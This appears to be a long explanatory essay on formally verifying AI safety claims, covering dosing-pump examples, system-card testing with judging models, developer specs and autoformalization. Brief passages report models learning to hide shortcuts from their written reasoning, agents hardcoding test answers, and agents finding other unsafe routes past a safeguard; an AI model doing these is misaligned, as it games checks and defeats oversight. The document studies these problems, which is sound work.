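A model can also satisfy a claim in a way the writer never intended, like the car that never moves. The risk grows when developers train the model to satisfy the claim, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that defeats the claim's purpose. For example, a model penalised for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning can learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

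One practitioner whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed looks for a simpler version of this in AI-written software. An AI agent can pass a set of tests by writing the expected answers into the program instead of solving the task. Developers can make this harder by keeping some of the tests out of training. A proof that a program satisfies a formula doesn't remove this problem, because the program can satisfy the formula by exploiting a loophole in it.

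### Why a proof gives only conditional trust

These difficulties support a general argument about what verification can achieve:

1. A verifier works only with a model and a formula.
2. No formal check can compare the formula with what people meant by the guideline.
3. A proof is therefore a reason to believe that the model follows the guideline only if there is a separate reason to believe that the formula matches it.

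The first premise is true of every verifier discussed so far. Some tools also look for type errors or preconditions that no input can meet, but these are still checks on the formula. The premise doesn't hold for every kind of oracle, because a person who judges outputs directly can use the guideline itself. But this produces that person's opinion about some outputs, not a proof about all of them.

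The second premise rests on a regress. A formal comparison needs two formal objects. If a clinician's idea of a safe dose exists only in the clinician's head, a program has nothing to compare the formula with. If the clinician writes it down as a second formula, the program can compare the two, but someone may then ask whether the second formula matches the idea.

People can still test a translation. The clinician could mark 50 combinations of dose and patient as safe or unsafe, and a program could check whether the formula classifies them the same way. A single mismatch shows that something is wrong, but 50 matches are weaker evidence that the formula is right, because different formulas can agree on all the examples. "At most 3 ml" and "at most 0.05 ml per kilogram" agree on every dose for a 60 kg patient, so examples from such patients can't show which one the clinician meant.

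Two people can also formalise a guideline separately and have a verifier search for a case where their formulas conflict. If one writes "at most 3 ml" and the other "at most 0.05 ml per kilogram", the verifier might return a 20 kg child and a dose of 2 ml, which the first allows and the second forbids. The clinician then only has to decide whether that dose is acceptable, which is much easier than reviewing a formula. A telecoms architect in the practitioner study recommends a similar separation when AI writes both a program and its tests, because if the same system writes both, "you test what you implemented and not what you should". Even working separately, two people can share a misunderstanding and two models can share an error.

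Counterexamples from ordinary verification also provide evidence about whether a formula matches a guideline. Those for the collision-avoidance networks led engineers to decide that Property 2 was at fault. Wing treats this as normal, since verification may lead people to change the property as well as the model. So the second premise is correct about formal proof, but people can still gather evidence about the match and measure how well a translation succeeds.

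People often had nothing definite in mind when they used these words, though the premise also assumes that they did. The defence customers who can't say how much success is enough have no number in mind for a formula to match. When a standards committee eventually gives a figure for "appropriate" accuracy, it will be making a decision that others can criticise as unwise but not as a mistranslation, because there was no earlier number to translate.

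Suppose a hospital translates "safe dose" into the formula "between 0 and 3 ml". It is 90% sure that meeting the formula would guarantee a safe dose, and 95% sure, from testing, that the model meets the formula. The chance that both are true is between 85% and 90%. A proof that the model meets the formula raises that chance to 90%, but more work on the proof can't raise it further. The remaining doubt is about the formula, so the hospital would do better to pay a pharmacist to review it. That review might take an hour, whereas reviewing a formula for "fair" could take years and end in disagreement.

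### Guaranteed safety and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Seshia and Wing, makes an ambitious case for formal safety claims even though they are conditional in this way. It proposes that developers give an AI system a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, so it doesn't require certainty about the future.

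For the pump, this would be a clear improvement on a limit for single doses. Suppose harm begins when a patient has more than 7 ml of the drug in the body, and in the world model, patients eliminate half of the drug between doses. With repeated doses of 3 ml, the amount after each dose is 3, 4.5, 5.25 ml and so on, never reaching 6 ml, so a proof can cover any number of doses. But a patient with damaged kidneys might eliminate only a quarter of the drug between doses. The amounts are then 3, 5.25, 6.94 and 8.2 ml, and the fourth dose is harmful even though the proof is correct, because its world model doesn't describe this patient.

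Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, and they apply to the physical world only as well as the symbols describe it. Dickson argues that, for the harms that worry people most, bodies and societies are too complex to model closely enough, and nobody could measure their present state in sufficient detail. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach doesn't need a complete or perfect model of the world and can start in narrower areas where adequate models can be built.

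One way to manage without a perfect model is to use a cautious one. The pump's designers could assume only that patients eliminate at least a quarter of the drug between doses. The amount in the body then stays below four times the dose, so a dose of up to 1.75 ml is safe for all these patients. However, patients with healthy kidneys would never have more than 3.5 ml in their bodies, which may be too little to treat them. Seshia and colleagues described a similar problem for self-driving cars in their 2016 paper. A model that allows for everything other road users might conceivably do is likely to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice.

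They suggested that the system should instead monitor the assumptions behind its proof. The pump could give 3 ml only while blood tests show that the patient eliminates at least half of the drug between doses, and otherwise give less or call a doctor. This works if the assumptions are few and concern things that can be measured, such as kidney function or the distance to the car in front. It is much harder to see how an instrument could confirm that a chatbot's advice isn't slowly making a person more dependent on it while the chatbot is in use. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for harms that occur through people's minds or society, and weakest for machines with a few well-understood physical effects.

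### What partial claims are good for

Wing doubts that anyone can formalise every desirable property and mentions transparency and ethics as possible exceptions. On this view, verification will always be limited to what people can formalise. But a property with no general formula can still have checkable consequences. Wing compares these properties to usability, which software engineers also want and can't define exactly. A hospital can still require that 95% of nurses in a trial set the correct dose on a pump within 30 seconds. A pump that fails this test is hard to use, even if no one can define usability exactly.

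Most useful partial claims about safety state something that must be true if the system is safe. If a drug pump is safe only when each dose is at most 3 ml, a single dose of 3.1 ml shows that it is unsafe, whatever else "safe" means. A proof that the pump never exceeds 3 ml rules out only one way of being unsafe. Other claims would be enough to guarantee what people want. "The pump never gives any drug" guarantees that there will be no overdose, but a violation is no cause for alarm. Readers who know which kind of claim they have can judge whether a proof or a counterexample is more informative.

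Seshia and colleagues list ten overlapping kinds of specification for neural networks, and many of them are partial in this sense. A bank may be unable to define a correct loan decision, but it can require that its model never refuse an applicant if it would approve an otherwise identical applicant with a lower income. Checking this requirement can reveal a serious fault in the model.

Partial claims can also concern the software around a model. Bosch and colleagues describe a government team that treats its language models as untrustworthy and masks personal data before a model receives it. "Respects privacy" has no formula, but engineers can test the claim "no unmasked identity number reaches the model" at the point where data enters, regardless of how the model works or whether anyone trusts it. However, the claim can be true even if the model could identify someone from an unusual job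 and a small village.

Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues (2022), in *Yes we care!*, suggest presenting limited claims to the public on "care labels", like those on clothes. The labels are for customers who want to use a machine-learning method the way they use a washing machine, without studying it. A label would combine theoretical guarantees about a method with tests of a particular implementation, including its running time and energy use. For example, one algorithm for calculating probabilities is exact but can be very slow, while another uses fewer resources but often overestimates or underestimates the probabilities. A customer can choose between the two without a definition of "trustworthy".

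A clothing label gives a specific instruction such as "wash at 30 degrees" rather than a verdict such as "good shirt". The equivalent for the pump would be "at most 3 ml per dose, for patients of at least 60 kg", which a nurse can check against the patient. If the manufacturer shortened this to "formally verified as safe", the nurse couldn't tell that the proof doesn't cover a child.

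## Claims about text written by language models

Suppose the hospital adds a chatbot that explains the pump's doses to patients. The chatbot is a *language model*, which writes its answer one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. The verifiers discussed so far need numerical limits on the inputs, and nobody can write such limits for "every question a patient might ask". People therefore check claims about text mainly by testing, and the result depends heavily on the oracle:

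| Claim about an answer | Oracle | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| It has at most 100 words | Word counter | Counts "3ml" as one word and "3 ml" as two |
| It gives a dose from 0 to 3 ml | Program that looks for numbers | Misses "a teaspoon", which is 5 ml |
| It doesn't help with a harmful request | Judging model or person | Takes a harmless answer for help |
| It supports a person in distress | Person | Two people disagree |

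### Instructions that a program can check

The best-known early test of the first kind is IFEval, which researchers at Google published in 2023. It has about 500 prompts and 25 kinds of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or using a certain keyword at least three times. GPT-4 followed every instruction in about 77% of the prompts. Even these simple checks needed some interpretation. An opening line like "Sure, here is your text" may break an instruction about how the text has to begin, so the researchers also reported a more lenient score that ignores such lines. In 2025 a team at the Allen Institute for AI published IFBench, which has 58 new kinds of instruction, and found that many models had learned to follow the familiar instructions without getting much better at following unfamiliar ones.

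A program can apply such a rule without error and still not serve the rule's purpose. If it rejects every answer with a number above 3 in front of "ml", it will reject the warning "never take 5 ml at once" and accept "take a teaspoon", which is about 5 ml. The hospital could instead require the chatbot to write the dose in a separate field, which a program can check exactly. Someone would still have to check that the sentences next to the field don't recommend a different dose.

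*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such fields for much harder tasks. Its 18 problems come from two contests in which teams have a few days to turn a loosely described practical problem into a mathematical model and a recommendation. An AI agent gets the problem, the data and a computer without internet access, and has four hours to write its main results into a file with named fields.

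A program then checks the results for impossible values and contradictions. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, a set of percentages must add up to 100, and a peak can't be lower than the average. Some limits come from the problem itself. In one problem, the agent designs a solar power plant that must produce at least 60 megawatts, with its mirrors mounted between 2 and 6 metres above the ground. An answer that breaks a limit scores zero, which happened seven times, mostly on the solar plant problem.

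Wu and colleagues also state the same conditions as 624 small theorems in Lean, a proof assistant like Agda. Each theorem is about particular whole numbers, such as that a height of 4 lies between 2 and 6, so proving it takes only arithmetic. The proofs guard against bugs in the checking program. As a test, the researchers changed ten numbers so that each broke a condition, and Lean rejected all ten.

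But both checks apply only to the numbers the agent reported. If an agent writes "60 megawatts" for a plant that would produce 40, the number passes both checks. Wu and colleagues point out that somebody has to recalculate the output from the layout to detect the error, and the file doesn't always contain enough of the layout to do so.

Answers that pass get a score for how close they are to those of prize-winning human teams. The comparison uses 94 papers, with 1 to 18 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 63.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, scored 59.8% at about a hundredth of the cost. These scores measure agreement with the human teams, who can be wrong. One problem is about whether momentum is real in tennis. Ten of the eleven human papers concluded that it is, so an answer that agrees with them scores 0.909 and the opposite answer scores 0.091,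 whatever the quality of the analysis. In another problem, about dancers carrying a dragon in a line, the human reference solution exceeded the speed limit, and the AI models had the right answer.

Differences in units can also prevent comparison. Some human-written papers gave an index of fish numbers as about 1,080, while AI models gave the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues dropped that comparison because the required format didn't specify a scale.

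### Testing the safety claims in two system cards

Researchers often use a language model, called a *judging model*, to decide whether an answer helps someone commit a crime, because no program can decide this by counting words. A recent test of published safety claims shows how often a judging model's decisions can be wrong.

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) took its claims from the *system cards* for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, documents in which developers describe a model, its risks and the results of their safety tests. A program selected 178 sentences from sections related to self-harm, violence and bias, and three researchers identified 56 of them as safety claims. They considered 29 of these testable by prompting the model. Eighteen of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or test procedures that outsiders can't repeat,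 and six concerned a single component, such as a filter, in isolation. The last three couldn't be tested objectively with any prompt.

To test the 29 claims, the researchers took 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public collection for measuring how often models refuse. Only 17 of the claims had at least one relevant request. A request that merely shared a claim's topic didn't count as relevant, since a request for help with violence doesn't test a claim about how a model talks to someone in crisis.

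Refusal was a suitable oracle for even fewer claims. One claim is that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts" even without elaborate tricks, so a model that complies with such a request supports it. The researchers found that compliance would count against 11 claims, and the SORRY-Bench requests covered nine of them.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. A program then produced 1,836 new prompts by rewording the requests, for example by paraphrasing them or naming a different group of people. Three judging models labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance, and the majority decided. In 312 cases, a model had refused the original request but apparently complied with the new version.

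The three researchers reviewed all 312 cases and confirmed only 19, or 6%. In 159 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so there was nothing wrong with answering. In 135 cases, the intent had survived or was unclear, so the researchers read the model's answer. In 94 of these, the model had not complied, although most of the judging models had decided it had.

Rewording usually preserved a prompt's harmful intent. In a separate sample of 150 reworded prompts, 89% had kept it, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. We should expect this gap because the test selects for apparent failures. If 11% of the 1,836 prompts have become harmless, a well-behaved model can properly answer about 200 of them, and the test will flag many of those answers, while real failures are rare by comparison. The figure of 19 could also be too low, because nobody read the answers that the judging models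 had labelled as refusals.

The 19 failures contradicted six of the nine claims, according to Moshood and colleagues. Their detailed results show that the failures and the contradicted claims are distributed very differently:

| Model and subject | Claims covered | Confirmed failures | Claims contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, mental health and self-harm | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, harmful and violent content | 2 | 6 | 0 |
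| Claude Opus 4.8, fairness and bias | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, harmful and violent content | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, fairness and bias | 0 | 4 | 0 |

One answer about mental health accounts for four of the six contradicted claims. At least ten of the failures contradict no claim, because the cards contain none that the failed requests test. "Six of nine" is therefore a poor measure of how often the models misbehave. It depends mostly on how many sentences the developer wrote about each subject and how broadly it worded them, so a developer could improve its result by making fewer claims.

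### Whether a list of slurs contradicts a claim about bias

Moshood and colleagues use the one contradicted claim about fairness as their main example. The claim comes from the part of Claude Opus 4.8's system card about BBQ, a benchmark of questions that can reveal social bias. Some of these questions don't contain enough information to answer, and the unbiased response is to say so. Anthropic, the developer, reports that the model also abstains on questions it could have answered, "which reduces informativeness but does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs".

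The original request asked for slurs to use against one ethnic group, and the model refused. The reworded request asked which slurs will be used against another group. The model listed some and described the list as potentially useful for education or content moderation. It did the same in four more runs. Moshood and colleagues acknowledge that the claim is about BBQ. But they argue that the claim's last words mean the model does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs, and that a list of slurs contradicts this.

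This reading doesn't fit the sentence. What "does not produce" unfair outputs is the model's habit of abstaining. With a precondition and a postcondition, the claim would be:

for every BBQ question that the model could have answered, if the model abstains, its output is not unfair or stereotyped

The request for slurs is not a BBQ question and the model did not abstain, so the answer meets neither part of the precondition. It may not break the postcondition either, because it's debatable whether a list of slurs that the model presents as information is an "unfair or stereotyped" output, even though such a list can be harmful. The rewording may also have changed the purpose of the request, since a teacher or a moderator could want to know which slurs people face.

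The same answer would clearly refute "the model never lists slurs on request", but the card doesn't contain that claim. If we leave this case out, five of eight claims are contradicted. The card's wording is part of the problem, because a quick reader could easily mistake the end of the sentence for a general promise.

The three researchers also agreed less on whether compliance counts against a claim than on any other step. Their agreement was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement, compared with 0.91 on whether a sentence was a claim at all. They settled disagreements by majority vote, which doesn't clarify the question.

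### Sampled answers and agreement between models

Moshood and colleagues submitted each of the 312 flagged prompts four more times, and the judging models again counted about 80% of the new answers as compliance. The claim "The model refuses this request" is therefore incomplete without a frequency. If it means "always refuses", one compliant answer refutes it. If it means "refuses at least 95% of the time", checking it requires sampling many answers and applying the bounds for pass proportions described earlier. The researchers report no reruns of the original requests, so the model might also have complied with some of those on a second try. That doesn't affect a claim of "always refuses", but it makes it harder to attribute the compliance to the rewording.

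Random sampling also complicates claims that two models agree. For text, "agree" can mean several things:

- *The same characters.* This is too strict for most purposes, since "3 ml" and "three millilitres" would count as a disagreement.
- *The same extracted answer*, such as the dose in a separate field. A program can compare these, and a tolerance ε works as it does for numerical models.
- *The same verdict from an oracle.* Two chatbots both pass the 3 ml limit if one recommends 1 ml and the other 2 ml, although a patient who asked both would be confused.
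- *The same probabilities* of giving each answer.

The last of these matters whenever the software samples. Suppose the chatbot answers a certain question with "2 ml" 80% of the time and "1 ml" 20% of the time. If we ask the chatbot and a perfect copy once each, they give the same dose with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A faulty copy that always answers "2 ml" matches the original 80% of the time, so it looks better than the perfect one. Counting matching pairs is thus a poor test of a copy. A better claim compares the probabilities directly:

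for every question x and dose d, |p(d given x) − q(d given x)| ≤ ε

Here p is the original's probability of giving the dose and q is the copy's. The claim holds for the perfect copy with ε = 0, but for the faulty copy only if ε is at least 0.2.

A tolerance for single tokens gives a much weaker guarantee for whole answers. Suppose two models' next-token probabilities are so close that, with the same random draws, they would pick the same token at least 99.9% of the time. For a 500-token answer, this guarantees identical text only about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Many of the differences will be harmless changes of wording, but one could change a medication dose.

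### Models that judge their own developer's rules

Moshood and colleagues started from what developers report about their models. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, started from the rules that developers publish for them. They turned each rule into prompts and verdicts in four steps:

1. They split the developer's document into separate statements, for example that a model should be "rationally optimistic".
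2. GPT-4.1 thought up situations in which the statement matters, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and wrote prompts for them. A judging model scored each attempt from 1 to 5 to guide the next round.
3. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly over the scores, and checked a small random sample by hand.
4. The tested model answered the prompts. A judging model received each answer together with the statement and examples of good and bad answers, and returned "true" or "false" with an explanation.

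The three documents had 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google, which gave 2,360 prompts. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers. In their main measure, a developer's own model writes the answers and judges them against that developer's rules. By this measure, Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The "gaps of up to 20" percent in the paper's summary are the difference between the best and the worst developer, which is about 18 percentage points. The three developers' models fell short of full compliance by 18 to 36 points.

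These figures don't rank the developers fairly, because each had to follow a different document. Google's dates from 2022 and covers Sparrow, a research chatbot, so a Gemini model that breaks those rules isn't necessarily breaking a promise Google made about Gemini. The figures also don't estimate how often users see a violation, because the researchers chose prompts that would bring out both good and bad answers. GPT-4.1 answered and judged the prompts while the researchers were refining them, so the prompts may be better at exposing its weaknesses than those of other models.

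A developer's own model is a reasonable judge for a minimum standard. If GPT-4.1 rejects an answer that GPT-4.1 wrote, then the answer, the verdict or the wording of the rule must be at fault, and OpenAI is responsible for all three. Because the judge is its own model, OpenAI also can't object that a competitor's model misunderstood its rules.

A judge's acceptance is much weaker evidence. A judge that accepts everything would give every model 100%, and a model that misunderstands a rule may break it and then approve its own text. Ahmed and colleagues compared the scores with averages over three judges from different developers and found little difference. This is some evidence that the models don't strongly favour their own answers, but judges from different developers can still make the same mistake.

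They appear to have done so for a rule about preventing imminent harm. Under OpenAI's document, the model should try to prevent the harm, but give only generic advice and add a disclaimer about its lack of training. Most models scored badly. In one example, the judges failed every answer shown because each explained how to perform CPR, which could have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the narrow wording of the rule instead of its spirit. But the wording seems to forbid detailed instructions, so the problem was at least partly in the rule, much like Property 2 of the aircraft networks. A higher score on this rule could mean that a model had become less helpful in an emergency.

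Another of OpenAI's rules, that refusals should be about one sentence long and never preachy, was much easier to judge. GPT models mostly followed it, while Claude models often wrote long refusals, even though they did better on OpenAI's document overall. That result is reliable, although how a refusal should be written is a matter of taste.

People can measure a judge's errors with the least effort by reading a sample of the answers it passed and a sample of those it failed. Moshood and colleagues read only the 312 flagged failures among 3,672 answers to the reworded prompts. Reading a sample of the passed answers too would have let them estimate how many failures the judges missed. Publishing the rates of both false failures and missed failures would let readers correct a compliance score for them.

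OpenAI also tests its models against its own rules. It reports 72% compliance for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The two-point fall could be a real decline or a difference in the judge's errors, and the percentages alone don't show which.

### Requirements that a system card leaves unstated

Many system cards report test results without stating what the model had to achieve. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the missing requirements. Two of them collected 74 claims from the card and worked out which requirement each claim seemed to support, and a third reviewed the results. They ended up with 22 requirements, with very uneven evidence for each. Of the 74 claims, 29 support the requirement that GPT-5 have little or no ability to help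 with chemical and biological weapons, and one supports "GPT-5 shall be fair".

The researchers drew the arguments for the weapons requirement and the fairness requirement as diagrams, with the conclusion at the top, supporting strategies below it and evidence at the bottom. In the fairness diagram, a single line runs from the conclusion that GPT-5 is fair, to the strategy of measuring its bias, to a BBQ score. OpenAI doesn't define fairness in the card or specify which groups or situations it covers. The BBQ score is a checkable claim about how GPT-5 answers BBQ questions, but the step from that score to "fair" is unsupported. A bank that uses GPT-5 to assess loans would learn nothing from the score about error rates in different groups.

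Several of the other requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models. For example, it should make up facts less often than they did and resist attempts to get around its restrictions at least as well. These comparisons are easier to test than "reliable" or "secure" because the earlier model's results set the threshold. But a model that makes up facts in 39% of its answers would meet the requirement if the earlier model did so in 40%.

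Reconstructing requirements also introduces errors. One of the 22 is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". This looks backwards, since OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a dangerous capability, with a threshold that calls for safeguards. A tester who relied on this requirement would reward GPT-5 for a capability that OpenAI monitors as a danger.

The GPT-5 card gives exact scores but doesn't specify which dated version of the model produced them. *Silent Updates*, a 2026 paper on what developers disclose after releasing a model, reports that the card uses general names such as "gpt-5-thinking", while OpenAI's customers can choose between dated versions. If an outsider gets a different score, nobody can tell whether the card's score was wrong or the outsider tested a different version.

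### OpenAI's Model Spec and the case for judgment

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consisted mostly of direct instructions to the model, but on 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI dropped most of the rules about style. It kept most of the others as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection.

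Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions are the same, and the order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users is essentially unchanged. Values now have a larger role, but given these similarities, the change is not a switch from rules to values.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand what people intend and value because they increasingly take actions with serious consequences in situations their instructions don't address. The CPR case is a good argument for this. A model that understood why the rule required generic advice, presumably to prevent injuries from amateur instructions, would also understand when to ignore that requirement. Adding an exception for CPR would fix that case but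 not choking, severe bleeding or any other emergency that the rule's writers didn't anticipate.

In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also recognises the opposite danger, that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can mention that the user might regret it, but shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

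A program can easily check whether the model sent the email after the user confirmed it. A judge has to decide whether the model should have warned that the user might regret sending it, because OpenAI asks for this only "when appropriate". If one judge thinks a warning was necessary and another finds it patronising, OpenAI's guidance doesn't settle which is right.

Values also conflict, as Mowshowitz notes of these five. Faithfulness to intent may favour sending the email at once, while care favours a warning. Unless the document specifies which value has priority in such a case, a developer can defend either response by naming the value that supports it. No answer could then count as a counterexample to the claim that the model follows its values. A fixed rule such as "always ask once before sending an angry email" may be cruder, but an outsider can tell when the model breaks it. Fixed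 rules also make it possible to compare one version of a model with the next.

Worked examples could reduce this problem by showing how to resolve a conflict. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. They are also poor tests, because a model with the wrong priorities would still pass. OpenAI could instead publish difficult cases, have a panel judge possible answers, and report the share of panelists who accept each one. Where the panel splits evenly, OpenAI could honestly claim only that either answer is acceptable.

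Some of the broad guidance already has consequences that a program can test. In the new version, the model has to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if it appears to be in a simulation or a test. An engineer can set up a task that looks like a simulation, give the model access to unrelated files, and compare those files before and after the task. Even one deleted file would show that the model didn't follow the guidance, without anyone having to define "care".

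Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. To make this a checkable claim, OpenAI would have to state how often the model's outputs reflect each value and name the model version, the prompts and the judge.

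## Using language models to translate guidelines, and checking the result

Turning a guideline into a formal claim takes someone who knows both the subject and the formal language, and few people know both. A language model can draft a formula for every sentence of a long policy. Someone then has to check whether each formula means the same as its sentence. This match in meaning is called *faithfulness*.

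### From a medical policy to code

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated a policy for an AI agent that reads and updates patients' medical records. The policy has 88 rules, for example that the agent should retrieve only the information it needs. Hong and colleagues had written it for an earlier study, starting from a draft by GPT-5.2, and had hand-coded checks for 23 of the rules. The translation is in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for stating which actions a system permits. It takes five steps:

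1. An ordinary program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and lists the actions the agent can take, with the data that belong to each. For a search, these include `_count`, the number of records requested.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives this list, the agent's instructions and the policy, and writes rules in Cedar.
3. A "hard critic", which is conventional software, looks for syntax errors, unknown actions, rules that conflict and rules that can never apply. The model gets the errors back and has up to three retries.
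4. A "soft critic", which is another language model, compares the rules with the original text and asks for changes.
5. When the agent runs, separate software checks each action against the finished rules and blocks the forbidden ones.

Shortened, the rule for "retrieve only what's needed" is:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
  action == Action::"ToolCall::get_observation" &&
  context.input._count > 50
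};
```

This blocks any search for more than 50 observations, such as blood-pressure readings, at once. Because the check runs outside the language model, a clever prompt can't change the limit. The policy doesn't mention the number 50. Mondl and colleagues chose it because legitimate searches in their recordings were usually for 10 records or fewer. The limit still lets an agent that needs one reading fetch 50, and it prevents a doctor from getting a year of daily readings in one search.

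The translation also changed some of the exceptions. The policy requires the agent to confirm whether the user wants a duplicate entry, but the code forbids all duplicates because the recordings contained no such confirmations. Another rule allows a prescription without full dosing instructions if someone has explicitly asked for a draft. The code only requires the agent to fill in an explanation field, and it accepts any text. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they concern what the agent says, and Cedar can only block actions.

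Mondl and colleagues tested the Cedar rules by replaying recorded runs of the agent. Even in runs where Hong and colleagues' checks had already been active, the rules blocked 55.7% of runs on ordinary tasks and 85.7% on tasks meant to provoke violations. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to the rules' wider coverage of the policy. That may be right, but overly strict rules would also block many runs. On the ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. In many of those runs, the agent had probably skipped the confirmation that the policy requires, but the study did not test whether an agent could still do its job under these rules.

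*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in AI agents. In one of these studies, a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed, and in most settings they finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

### Translations that parse, can be proved or are faithful

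A translation *parses* if it follows the grammar of the formal language, so that a program can read it. It is *provable* if a verifier can show that a particular model or program satisfies it. Neither property implies faithfulness, and a faithful translation may not be provable. For example, "the dose never exceeds 3 ml" can be exactly what a clinician meant, but no verifier can prove it for the compressed dosing model g, because g can recommend a dose above 3 ml.

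Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate the opposite case with a program that sorts a list. Suppose the formal specification requires only that the output is in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Adding further requirements rules out some wrong programs but not all:

| The output is in order and … | A wrong program that still passes |
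|---|---|
| (no further requirement) | Returns an empty list |
| contains every number in the input | Turns 3, 1 into 1, 2, 3 |
| also has the same length as the input | Turns 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2, 2 |
| contains each number as often as the input does | None |

A person can easily miss the problem in the third row. A language model can help find such gaps by searching for a trivial program that satisfies the specification, as in the AlphaVerus system.

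Parsing is the easiest of the three properties to achieve. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) translated requirements into temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The tool restricts the model to symbols the grammar allows, shows it similar solved examples and returns any syntax errors. For the small model Mistral-7B, this raised the share of outputs that parsed from 10.0% to 92.8%. The share with the right meaning rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%, so more than half of the outputs that parsed were still wrong.

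### How many valid translations are wrong

Larger models also produce valid but unfaithful translations. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had several systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into the proof assistant Lean. One system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read its error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations as well formed. To count as faithful, a translation also needed at least 9 points out of 10 from each of two judging models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 57.7% met this standard.

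Mistakes by the judges caused some of this 29.5-percentage-point gap. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that Lean accepted and the judges rejected. A majority found a real error in 54 of them, which accounts for 23.8 points, and considered the other 13 faithful. The judges were more reliable when they accepted a translation. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 randomly sampled acceptances. Correcting for both kinds of mistake suggests that about 61% of the agent's translations were faithful.

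Some errors were subtle. According to one textbook statement, a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. This is true when every matrix in the set has an inverse. But Lean's library defines an inverse for every matrix, using the zero matrix where no true inverse exists. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition of the Lean version without containing the identity, so the translation is false. One judging model and one of the three human reviewers gave the translation 10 out of 10.

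Error messages from Lean helped the agent produce more translations that Lean accepted, but made acceptance weaker evidence that a translation was faithful. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that Lean accepted, and the judges approved 45 of them (83%). With error messages as its only tool, it produced 203 that Lean accepted, and the judges approved 127 (63%). A model may change a statement's meaning while revising it to remove an error.

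Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, each translated 83.3% of the statements in a way that GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted. Two newer models then reviewed the 54 translations that Lean had accepted and GPT-5.2 had rejected, and classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed most of the others to the judge and some to textbook statements that were false or unclear. One reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5, which was partly checking its own work. However, Lean proved that the two versions were equivalent in nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, which shows that the judge was inconsistent without relying on the reviewers.

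As translations improve, we should expect a smaller share of a judge's rejections to be correct, for the same reason that most flagged chatbot answers turned out to be harmless. Zhang and colleagues calculate the effect for a judge that is wrong about 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%.

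Success rates also depend heavily on the task. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for agent safety. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. They rate the certainty of the evidence as "very low" for seven of their nine main conclusions. Their main search ended in May 2026, so the newest models may do better on this task too.

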